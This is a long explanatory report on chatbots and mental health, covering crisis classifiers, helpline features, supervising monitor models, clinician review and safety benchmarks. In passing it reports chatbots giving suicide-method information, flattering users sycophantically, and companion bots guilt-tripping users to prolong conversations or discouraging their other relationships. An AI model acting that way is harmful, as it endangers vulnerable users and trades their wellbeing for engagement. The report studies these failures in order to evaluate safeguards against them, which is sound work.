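*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by AI had slightly more social anxiety at the next survey, and socially anxious students later became lonelier. But feeling supported by AI also directly predicted slightly less loneliness. The study presents these as predictions, not as effects of the chatbot. None of these four studies shows that chatbots harm the average user's mental health, and the associations they found are small enough for modest confounding to explain.

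### The case that concern is overstated

Someone who thinks the alarm is excessive can argue that, among hundreds of millions of users, tens of thousands would die by suicide every year and many others would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. Journalists report the cases in which a chatbot behaved worst. Studies of ordinary users have found weak associations between chatbot use and harm, which illness could explain, and therapy trials have found small average benefits.

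Fears about addiction also have mixed support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that in Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. Perlis and colleagues compare worries about AI with those about social media. In two randomised trials, giving up social media for a short time improved people's mood only very slightly.

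Many people with a mental illness get no treatment at all, and for them a chatbot that is worse than a therapist could still be better than nothing. A policy that drove these users away might prevent a few notorious failures but deprive far more people of a small benefit.

### The case that harm is undercounted

The opposing argument is that harm may be undercounted because nobody has looked for it properly. Doctors rarely ask about chatbots, which limits reviews of clinical notes such as the Danish one, and relatives may never see the conversations. An American woman who died by suicide in February 2025 had talked to ChatGPT about her mental health for months, but her parents discovered this only five months after her death. Olisaeloka and colleagues see informal online groups for people who report AI-related psychosis as a sign that there are more cases than those published.

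Averages can also hide serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot improves the depression scores of 99 in every 100 users by 1 point and worsens the remaining user's score by 15. The average still improves by 0.84 points. A trial with 100 people in the chatbot group would show a small benefit, and researchers might attribute the one bad result to chance. Trials that exclude people in psychiatric treatment, as Kuta and colleagues' trial did, are even less likely to include someone who would get much worse.

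A small increase in risk would also matter at this scale. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, the earlier calculation implies 720 more deaths a year, spread over many countries. Public statistics would not reveal the increase, because national suicide rates vary by more than that from year to year. Chatbots could also cause harm that would not appear in any list of cases, for example if someone put off seeing a doctor for a year because a chatbot was comforting enough.

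Both cases can be right, because they concern different people. There is fairly good evidence that a few weeks of ordinary use does not cause large harm on average, but the evidence is much weaker for people who are suicidal or prone to psychosis, or who talk to a chatbot for hours every day. Chat logs show that chatbots have sometimes behaved dangerously with such people, and the trials have included few of them.

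### Data that only the companies hold

Chatbot companies know who used which version of a chatbot, for how long, and what the chatbot wrote. They can see whether a user's messages became more hopeless after a model update, or whether someone who received a crisis-line number came back calmer. They know how often their crisis detection triggers and what happens next in the conversation. Outside researchers mostly depend on logs that users donate and the few figures that companies choose to publish.

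OpenAI's October 2025 percentages are easy to misuse. Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, applies them to 2.4 billion messages and gets a figure ten times too high for messages with signs of psychosis or mania: 2.4 million a week, when 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000. OpenAI could prevent such mistakes by publishing the totals alongside the percentages.

An analysis of more than three million conversations, led by OpenAI researchers, found signs of dependence and less social contact among a subset of people with prolonged daily use, while briefer use was associated with better well-being, according to Perlis and colleagues. These findings are correlational, but OpenAI's A/B tests of new models could show cause and effect if the company compared the two groups on later signs of crisis as well as user approval.

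Researchers could measure an effect on suicide itself only on a very large service. If 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a trial would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in deaths. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI does not normally learn when one of them dies. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records, which would require strong privacy protections and the cooperation of health authorities. A smaller study could compare consenting users' conversations in the weeks before a hospital admission with their own conversations in calmer months. This would remove the influence of lasting traits such as personality, but a worsening illness could still explain a change in their chatbot use.

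## Safeguards built into the product

A chatbot company cannot count on the language model alone to respond well in a crisis, so it adds other software and, in some products, human reviewers. Suppose someone who has been complaining about work for an hour writes, "I just want it to be over," which may refer to a project or to their life. A classifier scores the message for risk. If the score is high, the product can switch the conversation to another model, change the reply, display a crisis line or bring in a reviewer, who may alert someone the user knows.

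Ben-Zion's *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (2025), a comment in *Nature*, proposes that chatbots disclose that they are not human, detect distress, keep to conversational boundaries and undergo audits. Of these safeguards, companies have published the most about detecting distress.

### Scoring the message

Crisis detection usually relies on a small AI model that reads the conversation and estimates how likely the latest message is to signal danger. The company sets a threshold, and the software acts on any score above it. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not.

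In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe such a classifier, which they built at the health company Sword Health. It labels each message as safe, a sign of self-harm risk or a sign of risk to others. It should treat "I'm drowning in work" as safe but flag "I want to end it". The classifier also reads the earlier messages, which might clarify what the user meant by "it".

To test the MindGuard classifier, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages. Only 3.7% of the messages signalled danger, although a quarter of the conversations contained at least one. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the dangerous messages, the two versions of MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% and 4.1% of the safe ones. The best two general-purpose classifiers wrongly flagged 6.6% and 8.4%,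 and two others wrongly flagged more than 70%. These rates are approximate because the test contained only about 42 dangerous messages.

Classifiers also miss real danger. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when ChatGPT showed content it should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time can also miss a risk that develops over several, for example if someone mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Thursday.

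OpenAI has since tried to close this gap with "safety summaries", which the company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, the update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. The company did not give the rates before and after, so readers can't work out how many responses were still unsafe. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first leaves four times as many failures.

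The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal in later conversations.

### Why most alarms are false

The false positives that can inflate OpenAI's estimates also affect live crisis detection, where they can far outnumber the real cases. Assume that a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With 800 million weekly users:

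- users at risk: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000
- correct flags: 1,200,000 × 0.9 = 1,080,000
- wrong flags: 798,800,000 × 0.01 = 7,988,000
- share of flags that are correct: 1,080,000/9,068,000 = 12%

The table repeats the calculation with other false-alarm rates. The last two rates come from the Sword Health test, the first for the better MindGuard version and the second for the best general-purpose classifier.

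| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | 57% |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 8.0 million | 12% |
| 3.1% | 1.1 million | 24.8 million | 4% |
| 6.6% | 1.1 million | 52.7 million | 2% |

The Sword Health rates do not apply directly to ChatGPT. They come from therapy-like conversations, where even safe messages are often about depression or trauma, and a detector should be much less likely to flag a recipe request by mistake. But those rates are per message, and most people send many messages. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, independently each time, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% per user is therefore quite hard to achieve.

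OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February. User growth increases the number of both correct and wrong flags but does not change the share that are correct.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the software shows a hotline number, 8 million people a week see a number they don't need, and most can ignore it. But Farinhas and colleagues warn that treating every painful disclosure as an emergency can disrupt a supportive conversation and make people less willing to confide.

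If the software called the police, it would send them to 8 million people a week who had shown no sign of planning suicide. Many people already hide suicidal thoughts from helplines because they fear such a visit, and users would come to fear the same from chatbots.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. They would pass on 972,000 real cases and about 400,000 false ones, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the process would catch 81% of people at risk instead of 90%, and 400,000 mistaken police visits a week would still be unacceptable.

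Reviewing 9 million flags at five minutes each would also take nearly 19,000 people a 40-hour week. A company with a small review team has to set a stricter threshold so that it sends the team far fewer cases, and it misses more emergencies as a result.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes referring cases to the police only after human review, and only when there is an imminent and credible risk to other people. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT urges the user to seek emergency help. Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts* reports that Meta is exploring ways to contact emergency services when it detects an imminent risk.

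### Changing the model or the reply

Once a conversation is flagged, the software can reroute it to a different model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was rerouting sensitive conversations that began on other models to safer ones. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the company had earlier promised to send conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

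Rerouting helps only if the classifier detects the danger and the second model handles a crisis better than the first. Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee better handling, since it made little difference in the DelusionEval and K-Bench tests. A sudden change of manner could also feel like rejection to a user who is attached to the chatbot and has just disclosed something painful.

OpenAI estimates that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its own standards became 65% less common after its 2025 changes. It introduced rerouting alongside a retrained model and other safeguards, so the figure does not show how much rerouting contributed.

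The company can also keep the same model and add an instruction to the conversation. Farinhas and colleagues tested this by running 145 scripts five times each. In each script, a simulated patient began with ordinary stress and later disclosed a crisis, such as suicidal intent or a threat to someone else. When the classifier flagged a message, the software told the chatbot to respond to the danger.

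Without a classifier, a chatbot running on the model GLM-4.6 carried on with ordinary therapy in 25.1% of conversations. With the smaller version of the MindGuard classifier, that fell to 7.6%, and harmful replies fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. GLM-4.6 had also labelled MindGuard's training data and judged the results, which may have biased them in MindGuard's favour. The test counted any suitable safety response as a success and did not measure whether the conversation that followed was helpful.

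Most of the influences on a chatbot's reply are in place before the user writes anything. Anthropic trains Claude on how to respond to people in distress and gives it further guidance in a system prompt. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give a partial or general answer when full detail would be dangerous. If the model still writes something dangerous, a classifier that checks its output can block the reply.

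Training also has to cover recovery from bad replies. Anthropic tested this ability by having newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles that older models had sometimes handled badly. The newer models read the earlier replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 continued appropriately in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

In a similar test on sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and says this pushback could sometimes feel excessive to users.

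### Showing a crisis line

The most visible safeguard is a message with a helpline number. In the United States, ChatGPT refers people to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and in the United Kingdom to the charity Samaritans. Elsewhere it directs them to an international directory.

Claude's website shows a banner with ways to call, text or chat with a trained person. The numbers come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. Under Anthropic's written protocol, the banner should also appear when a user wants to help someone else in distress, or is reading or writing fiction that centres on suicide.

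According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a separate detection system triggers the banner, and the company would rather show it unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. That preference is reasonable because users can dismiss the banner and their response doesn't affect their account. Once shown, the banner doesn't appear again for about two hours. This keeps novelists from seeing it repeatedly as they write, but someone whose condition worsens in that time may not see the helpline information again unless Claude includes it in a reply.

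The banner also links to a safety plan from the non-profit Koko. In about five minutes, the user writes down their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. Anthropic recommends making the plan at a calmer time and contacting a helpline during a crisis.

Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a "one-touch" panel that Gemini shows when a conversation suggests a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. In the United States, users can call, text or chat with a crisis worker, and the option remains available for the rest of the conversation, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*. When the signs are milder, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available".

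It is easier to show users a helpline number than to get them to call it. Anthropic cites evidence that crisis counselling reduces distress, but this evidence applies only to people who contact a service. In their descriptions of these features, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many users go on to contact a helpline or what happens to them afterwards.

Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. This is good evidence that Claude offers these resources in an obvious crisis, but the testers were not in crisis themselves, so the test doesn't show whether users who are would call.

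A referral can also be a way of ending the conversation. Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* quotes psychiatrist John Torous as saying that a chatbot typically tells a suicidal user, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Anthropic's protocol instead has Claude stay supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people. This is closer to what clinicians recommend, since a caller may have to wait for a helpline to answer.

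In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, professionals who examined the companion chatbot Replika found that it rarely pointed users towards outside support and did not limit how long they spent on it or how fast the relationship developed. One said, "I could have spent all night on it." Many thought Wysa, whose replies felt more impersonal, was less likely to make users dependent.

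### Telling another person

Handover means moving the user from the chatbot to a person. With a crisis line, the user must make the first contact, and may be unable or unwilling to do so. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults an alternative, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names another adult as a trusted contact, and that person has a week to accept.

If the detection system later finds a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person and suggests how to begin. A trained reviewer then examines the situation, ideally within an hour. If the reviewer shares the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message contains no part of the conversation.

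This design addresses several problems with calling the police. Users choose who hears about a crisis, reviewers filter out false alarms, and a mistaken alert leads to an awkward conversation rather than a police visit. But an hour can be too long in an emergency, and a contact who is asleep may not see the message until morning. The advance warning respects the user's wishes, though it could also prompt them to stop writing or remove the contact.

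The larger problem is that Trusted Contact does nothing for people who haven't set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account in September, and ChatGPT did not mention the feature. When the producer asked about it, the chatbot at first suggested that they were thinking of another app. The feature also did not work in voice conversations, although OpenAI said it was working on this. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

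Suicide prevention specialists told NPR that they saw some promise in letting chatbot users name a contact. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a non-profit with peer support groups for people who have been suicidal, said that members had asked for a contact they could choose in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may be the least likely to name anyone, and a settings page cannot help them choose someone the way a therapist would.

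OpenAI's and Meta's parental alerts apply the same principle to teenagers, and Meta says in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it accepts some false alarms when a teenager's meaning is unclear. Anthropic, which restricts Claude's website to adults, describes no equivalent for users' friends or relatives. It says it does not send conversations to helplines or Koko.

### Telling users that they are talking to software

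Ben-Zion's simplest proposal is that chatbots tell users they are talking to an AI, which some laws now require. People are entitled to know this, but the evidence that reminders protect them from attachment is weak.

Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. The researchers showed participants identical AI-generated replies, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them.

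The published paper adds that the effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also found a supposedly human reply less supportive when they suspected that AI had helped with it.

These experiments suggest that labeling a reply as AI-generated can make it less comforting. They do not show that labels make people less attached, because participants judged replies rather than building a relationship over months. Many users of companion chatbots become attached even though they already know, without a reminder, that they are talking to an AI.

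In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that regularly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). Someone who has just said that the chatbot is the only one who listens might take the reminder to mean that nobody listens.

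Laestadius and Campos-Castillo told The Independent that trusting a chatbot not to judge leads people to confide in it and then become attached, so a reminder that it isn't human might strengthen the attachment. They based this argument on related research, not a trial of reminders, and they accept that carefully worded and timed reminders can be useful.

Chatbots should disclose clearly at the start that they are AI and answer honestly whenever a user asks. A user who believes that the chatbot is sentient may need a reminder more than one who is merely lonely. Companies could test the wording and timing of reminders by varying them across users, then measuring users' distress and the time they spend with other people.

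The evidence for break reminders has a similar gap. ChatGPT suggests a pause during very long sessions, which OpenAI lists among its safeguards, but the company has not published any measurement of the effect. A reminder could help someone who has lost track of time. It probably does less for someone with mania who feels no need for sleep, and it could interrupt a frightened user who has just begun to explain what is wrong. Users can carry on after reading the reminder, so the number shown would be poor evidence of whether anyone took a break.

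### Supervising systems and conversational boundaries

A crisis classifier watches the user for signs of danger, but a chatbot can also behave badly towards someone who isn't in crisis. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tested a system called SHIELD that monitors the chatbot's side of the conversation. A second language model reads each exchange and either lets it pass or adds a warning. Its instructions define five kinds of boundary violation:

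- encouraging excessive attachment, for instance by claiming real feelings
- failing to maintain boundaries when a user makes inappropriate advances
- taking part in role-play of abuse, coercion or crime
- using guilt or similar tactics to prolong a conversation
- discouraging relationships with other people

The researchers gave 100 invented prompts to five models, and one psychotherapist on the team judged the replies. Of 498 usable exchanges, 64 (12.9%) were inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these and missed 26 (5.2% of all usable exchanges). It also wrongly flagged 22 of the 434 appropriate exchanges.

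The paper presents this as a reduction in inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%. That calculation counts every flagged reply as dealt with, but in the paper's example, the user still sees the reply with a warning. The study did not measure whether warnings changed what users felt or did. It also used only single-message prompts, so it could not capture an unhealthy relationship that develops over months.

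SHIELD's warnings, too, would be less reliable where inappropriate replies are rare. In the test, 63% of the warnings were correct, partly because the researchers had written many of the prompts to provoke bad replies. If only 1% of a companion's replies were inappropriate, about 11% of the warnings would be correct at the same detection and error rates, and users might soon ignore them.

Results also depend on the supervising model and its instructions. With the briefest instructions, 9.0% of exchanges were still inappropriate and unflagged. Llama Guard 4, a model built for content safety, flagged none of the inappropriate replies, perhaps because its training covered more obvious dangers than a companion making a user feel guilty.

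Ben-Zion and colleagues expect companion companies to resist such systems because they slow replies and can discourage the engagement that earns the companies money. A company could also choose a threshold that rarely interrupts anyone.

Mindy Nunez Duffourc, Falk Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert have proposed an independent AI supervisor, which they call a "Good Samaritan AI". According to Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*, it would accompany chatbots that remember past conversations, and it would warn users about dangerous patterns and direct them to help. The researchers consider it necessary because they think telling vulnerable users that they are talking to an AI is not enough to protect them.

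The proposal has no test results yet. A supervisor with access to months of conversations could detect a gradual decline that a message-by-message classifier would miss, but it would also hold a detailed record of the user's most private thoughts. Its designers would have to decide who runs it, who can read that record and whether a user may turn it off. If the chatbot's maker ran the supervisor, the company would have the same conflict of interest as with any other safeguard that shortens conversations.

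## Expert review and independent testing

Every safeguard depends on someone's judgement of what makes a good reply. Companies mostly make that judgement themselves, with advice from clinicians. The value of this advice depends on when clinicians give it and whether the company is free to ignore it.

### What clinicians can contribute

Clinicians can first define a good reply in enough detail that other people and software can apply the definition. "Respond with empathy" is too vague to test, so a clinician might instead specify that the chatbot should ask directly about suicide when a user says their family would be better off without them.

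Clinicians can write test cases for chatbots. An engineer will probably type an explicit statement of suicidal intent. A clinician who has treated suicidal patients may also think of a user who has just given away their dog and says they finally feel calm. Clinicians can then grade the chatbot's replies, or grade a sample to check the accuracy of an automated grader.

A release threshold is a result that a model must achieve before the company launches it. Thresholds are hard to set because the worst failures are rare. By the same rule of thumb as for trial participants, 300 test conversations without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1%. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1% of them would be 12,000 people. Clinicians can also identify failures, such as describing a suicide method, that are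 unacceptable however high the model's average score.

After a death or a near miss, clinicians could read the whole conversation alongside the person's medical history and find the first reply where a trained person would have acted differently. The company could then add that situation to its tests.

### OpenAI's clinician network

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on the changes to ChatGPT that it announced in October 2025. They wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and gave general advice. OpenAI's list of their tasks does not include setting a pass mark or deciding whether to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had doubts about it.

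OpenAI used the same taxonomies to estimate how many users were in trouble and to describe how ChatGPT should and should not reply to them. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes such reliance from healthy use. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its definitions, retrained the model and measured its replies again.

The table compares the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. The first two columns of figures give the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's taxonomies in automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The last two columns show how much less often the updated model gave unsatisfactory replies, first according to OpenAI's estimate for real conversations and then according to clinicians' ratings.

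| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | Estimated fall in real conversations | Fall in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians reported the smallest improvement on all three subjects. For psychosis and mania, unsatisfactory replies fell by about 90% in the automated test but by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The older model used for comparison may explain part of the difference. Still, the clinicians' figures suggest a real improvement, though a smaller one than the rise from 27% to 92%.

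Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is moderate agreement, since two people choosing at random between two answers would agree at least half the time. A score of 97% therefore means that the automated grader found the replies consistent with OpenAI's taxonomy, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of them.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges the fear, then states that no aircraft or outside force can do this. Clinicians might disagree about this reply, because some would avoid contradicting the user so directly, while others might think a frightened user needs to be told.

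### Why hard tests do not give real-world error rates

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. Developers would learn little from easy cases about what to fix. A score of 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with people showing signs of psychosis.

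Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of conversations about delusions are as hard as those in the test, and that a model fails in 73% of these and 1% of the rest. It would fail in about 2.4% of conversations overall. Cutting its failure rate on the hard ones to 8% would reduce the overall rate to 1.1%, a much smaller improvement than the one on the test.

Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the difference between two models. If two models each failed in 5% of conversations, independently of each other, then on a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI has not published enough about how it chose the cases to show how much this contributed to its results.

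### Why self-grading is weak evidence

OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, selected the conversations, used the taxonomies to help train the model, and then used language models to score its replies against the same taxonomies. Training a model on the standard used to test it is a sensible way to improve it, but a mistake in the standard will affect both the replies and the scores. For instance, if a taxonomy rewards hotline numbers too heavily, the model will learn to give them and the grader will give those replies high scores.

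Outsiders cannot repeat a company's tests without the conversations and graders it used. The company also decides which results to publish, and poor results can harm its sales or help someone who is suing it. Its tests are still useful for finding faults, especially because it can draw cases from real conversations that outsiders never see, but they are weaker evidence that a product is safe enough.

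### Mental health tests in 2026 system cards

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra performed at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the company's safety tests. Astra improved significantly on tests using conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message revealed the danger. It also did better on tests for under-18s, including those on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

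OpenAI ran its main tests without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the results show how the model itself behaves. The company warns against comparing scores across system cards because it changes its policies, graders and test cases. Readers therefore cannot use the 92% figure from October 2025 to work out how much safer ChatGPT has become since.

Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was worse in some respects than earlier models at replying to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems, and some child-safety problems, by updating the system prompt on Claude's website. Apps that other companies built on the same model would not automatically benefit from that change.

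The next release also had mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tests on many kinds of harmful request, including some outside mental health. The model gave undesirable replies to single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The website's system prompt again improved the results. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and deserves credit for publishing results that show a newer model doing worse. These results are also a reason to repeat safety reviews for each new model.

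### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an automated test that anyone can run, because its code, simulated users and scoring guide are public. Spring Health, a mental health company, led its development. The first version covers only suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step process.

First, a language model plays a user with a particular age, history and level of suicide risk, and talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. The May 2026 version has 100 such users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. Those 10 show whether the chatbot detects risk where there isn't any. The developers recommend running two conversations with each user. The conversations are new every time, so a company cannot simply train its chatbot on the right answers.

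Next, a second language model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five subjects, starting with the most serious failures in each. Once the judge finds a failure, it rates the chatbot on that subject as "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" and moves on to the next subject, so developers can see which failure led to a bad rating. If it finds none, the rating is "best practice". Finally, the software adds up the ratings for each subject.

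In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version against human judgement. They used ten simulated users to generate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The table shows the most common reason for a "high potential for harm" rating on each subject.

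| Subject | Most common serious failure | Share of clinicians' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting possible risk | Missing a sign of risk | 1.5% |
| Confirming the risk | Not establishing whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| Guiding the user to human care | Not naming a valid 24-hour crisis service | 15.2% |
| Supportive conversation | Blaming the user, or validating them too much | 0.4% each |
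| Keeping to the limits of AI | Diagnosing the user with a mental illness | 10.0% |

The chatbots nearly always responded to some sign of danger, but in about half of the ratings they had not found out whether the user was suicidal or safe. In a further 3.7% of ratings, a chatbot had given information about possible suicide methods.

Any two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. If they had assigned the four possible ratings at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 28% of the time. The clinicians scored 0.77 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's figures of 71% to 77% are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with this score. With a similar correction, they would be at most 0.42 to 0.54.

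The automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.77 to 0.82, depending on which of four language models was used. But the clinicians' majority rating was "potentially very harmful" in 106 cases, and the judge missed 15% to 23% of them, depending on the model. A company that relied on VERA-MH alone could therefore overlook a substantial share of the worst behaviour.

Clinicians also rated how realistically the simulated users communicated at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and often found them repetitive. The users were meant to vary in how openly they disclosed suicidal thoughts, but only 36.5% of the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level. This matters because chatbots do worst when people only hint at suicide. None of the ten simulated users was under 18. The researchers do not yet know whether a good score predicts better outcomes for real people.

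Belli and colleagues later ran the larger version of the test on models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Scores are based only on the model's text, so having a crisis banner or a human reviewer does not improve them.

### Who pays for the tests

Spring Health paid for the validation study, employed the study's clinicians and sells its own AI product. All of the study's authors worked for the company and held shares in it. Mathew, in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, says this product scored 82 out of 100, better than general-purpose chatbots. It first scored 76, and the company used the results to improve it. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers and policymakers to require the test when they adopt AI.

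Spring Health would therefore benefit if its customers adopted a test on which its product does well. The comparison is also uneven, because the product has a narrow job, helping people prepare for a first therapy session, and the company had already revised it in response to the test. Belli and colleagues warn against relying on a single score and acknowledge that companies could tailor a model to the published users or report only their best run. Because the code is public, a university or a competitor can check the results, which partly offsets the conflict of interest.

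Another clinician-led test, mPACT, has a different conflict of interest. Its maker, Mpathic, earns money by advising leading AI developers on how their models should behave in conversations like those in the test. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations about suicide for mPACT. The six models tested generally handled explicit danger well but had trouble with subtler signs, and did worse on eating disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on suicide.

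### What the Partnership on AI recommends

A shared test would help only if companies agreed on what it should measure. In their May 2026 primer, Saltz and Leibowicz find that the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts, what counts as a suitable reply, when to involve a person or how to measure success. Legal worries and competition discourage companies from sharing what they learn. Most of the developers they examined had published policies on suicide and self-harm, but were less consistent in documenting how they detect a crisis and evaluate their response.

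The primer accompanied a workshop in March with more than 50 participants, including AI developers, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They agreed that companies measuring their own products against their own standards is not enough. The recommendations include:

- a benchmark shared across the industry
- common guidance on what chatbots should do before, during and after a crisis
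- a neutral organisation to hold sensitive conversation data and give researchers access to it
- a standing advisory group of developers, clinicians, evaluators and people with personal experience
- better "warm handoffs", in which the person or service now helping someone connects them directly with the next one

The neutral data holder would do most to help outside researchers. It would also need strong protections, since a leak could expose people's most private disclosures. The Partnership on AI plans to pursue the advisory group. OpenAI hosted the workshop, whose planners set aside enforcement and outside oversight. That choice may have made it easier for companies to attend, but the recommendations do not cover who could stop an unsafe release.

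### Three models of review

A reviewer's powers matter more than who the reviewer is. The table shows how those powers usually differ under three models of review, although contracts and laws can change the details.

| | Advisory council | Independent audit with access | Approval before sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can delay a release? | The company | The company, unless a contract or law gives the auditor this power | The regulator |
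| Who sees the data? | Members see what the company chooses to show them | Auditors see the systems and records covered by their agreement | The regulator sees what the law requires the company to submit |
| Who publishes the findings? | Usually the company | The auditor, if the agreement allows it | The regulator, often as a summary |

OpenAI has an advisory council on well-being and AI, and Anthropic works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Such groups can influence a product early, when it is easy to change. But if a company ignores their advice, the public may never find out.

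Auditors can examine evidence that a council might not see, such as real conversations in which crisis detection failed. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2026 auditing framework that lists suicide among the harms to examine and sets four levels of assurance, with deep access and continuous monitoring. The value of such an audit would depend on the contract. An auditor who needs the company's permission to publish, or hopes to be rehired, has a reason to soften critical findings.

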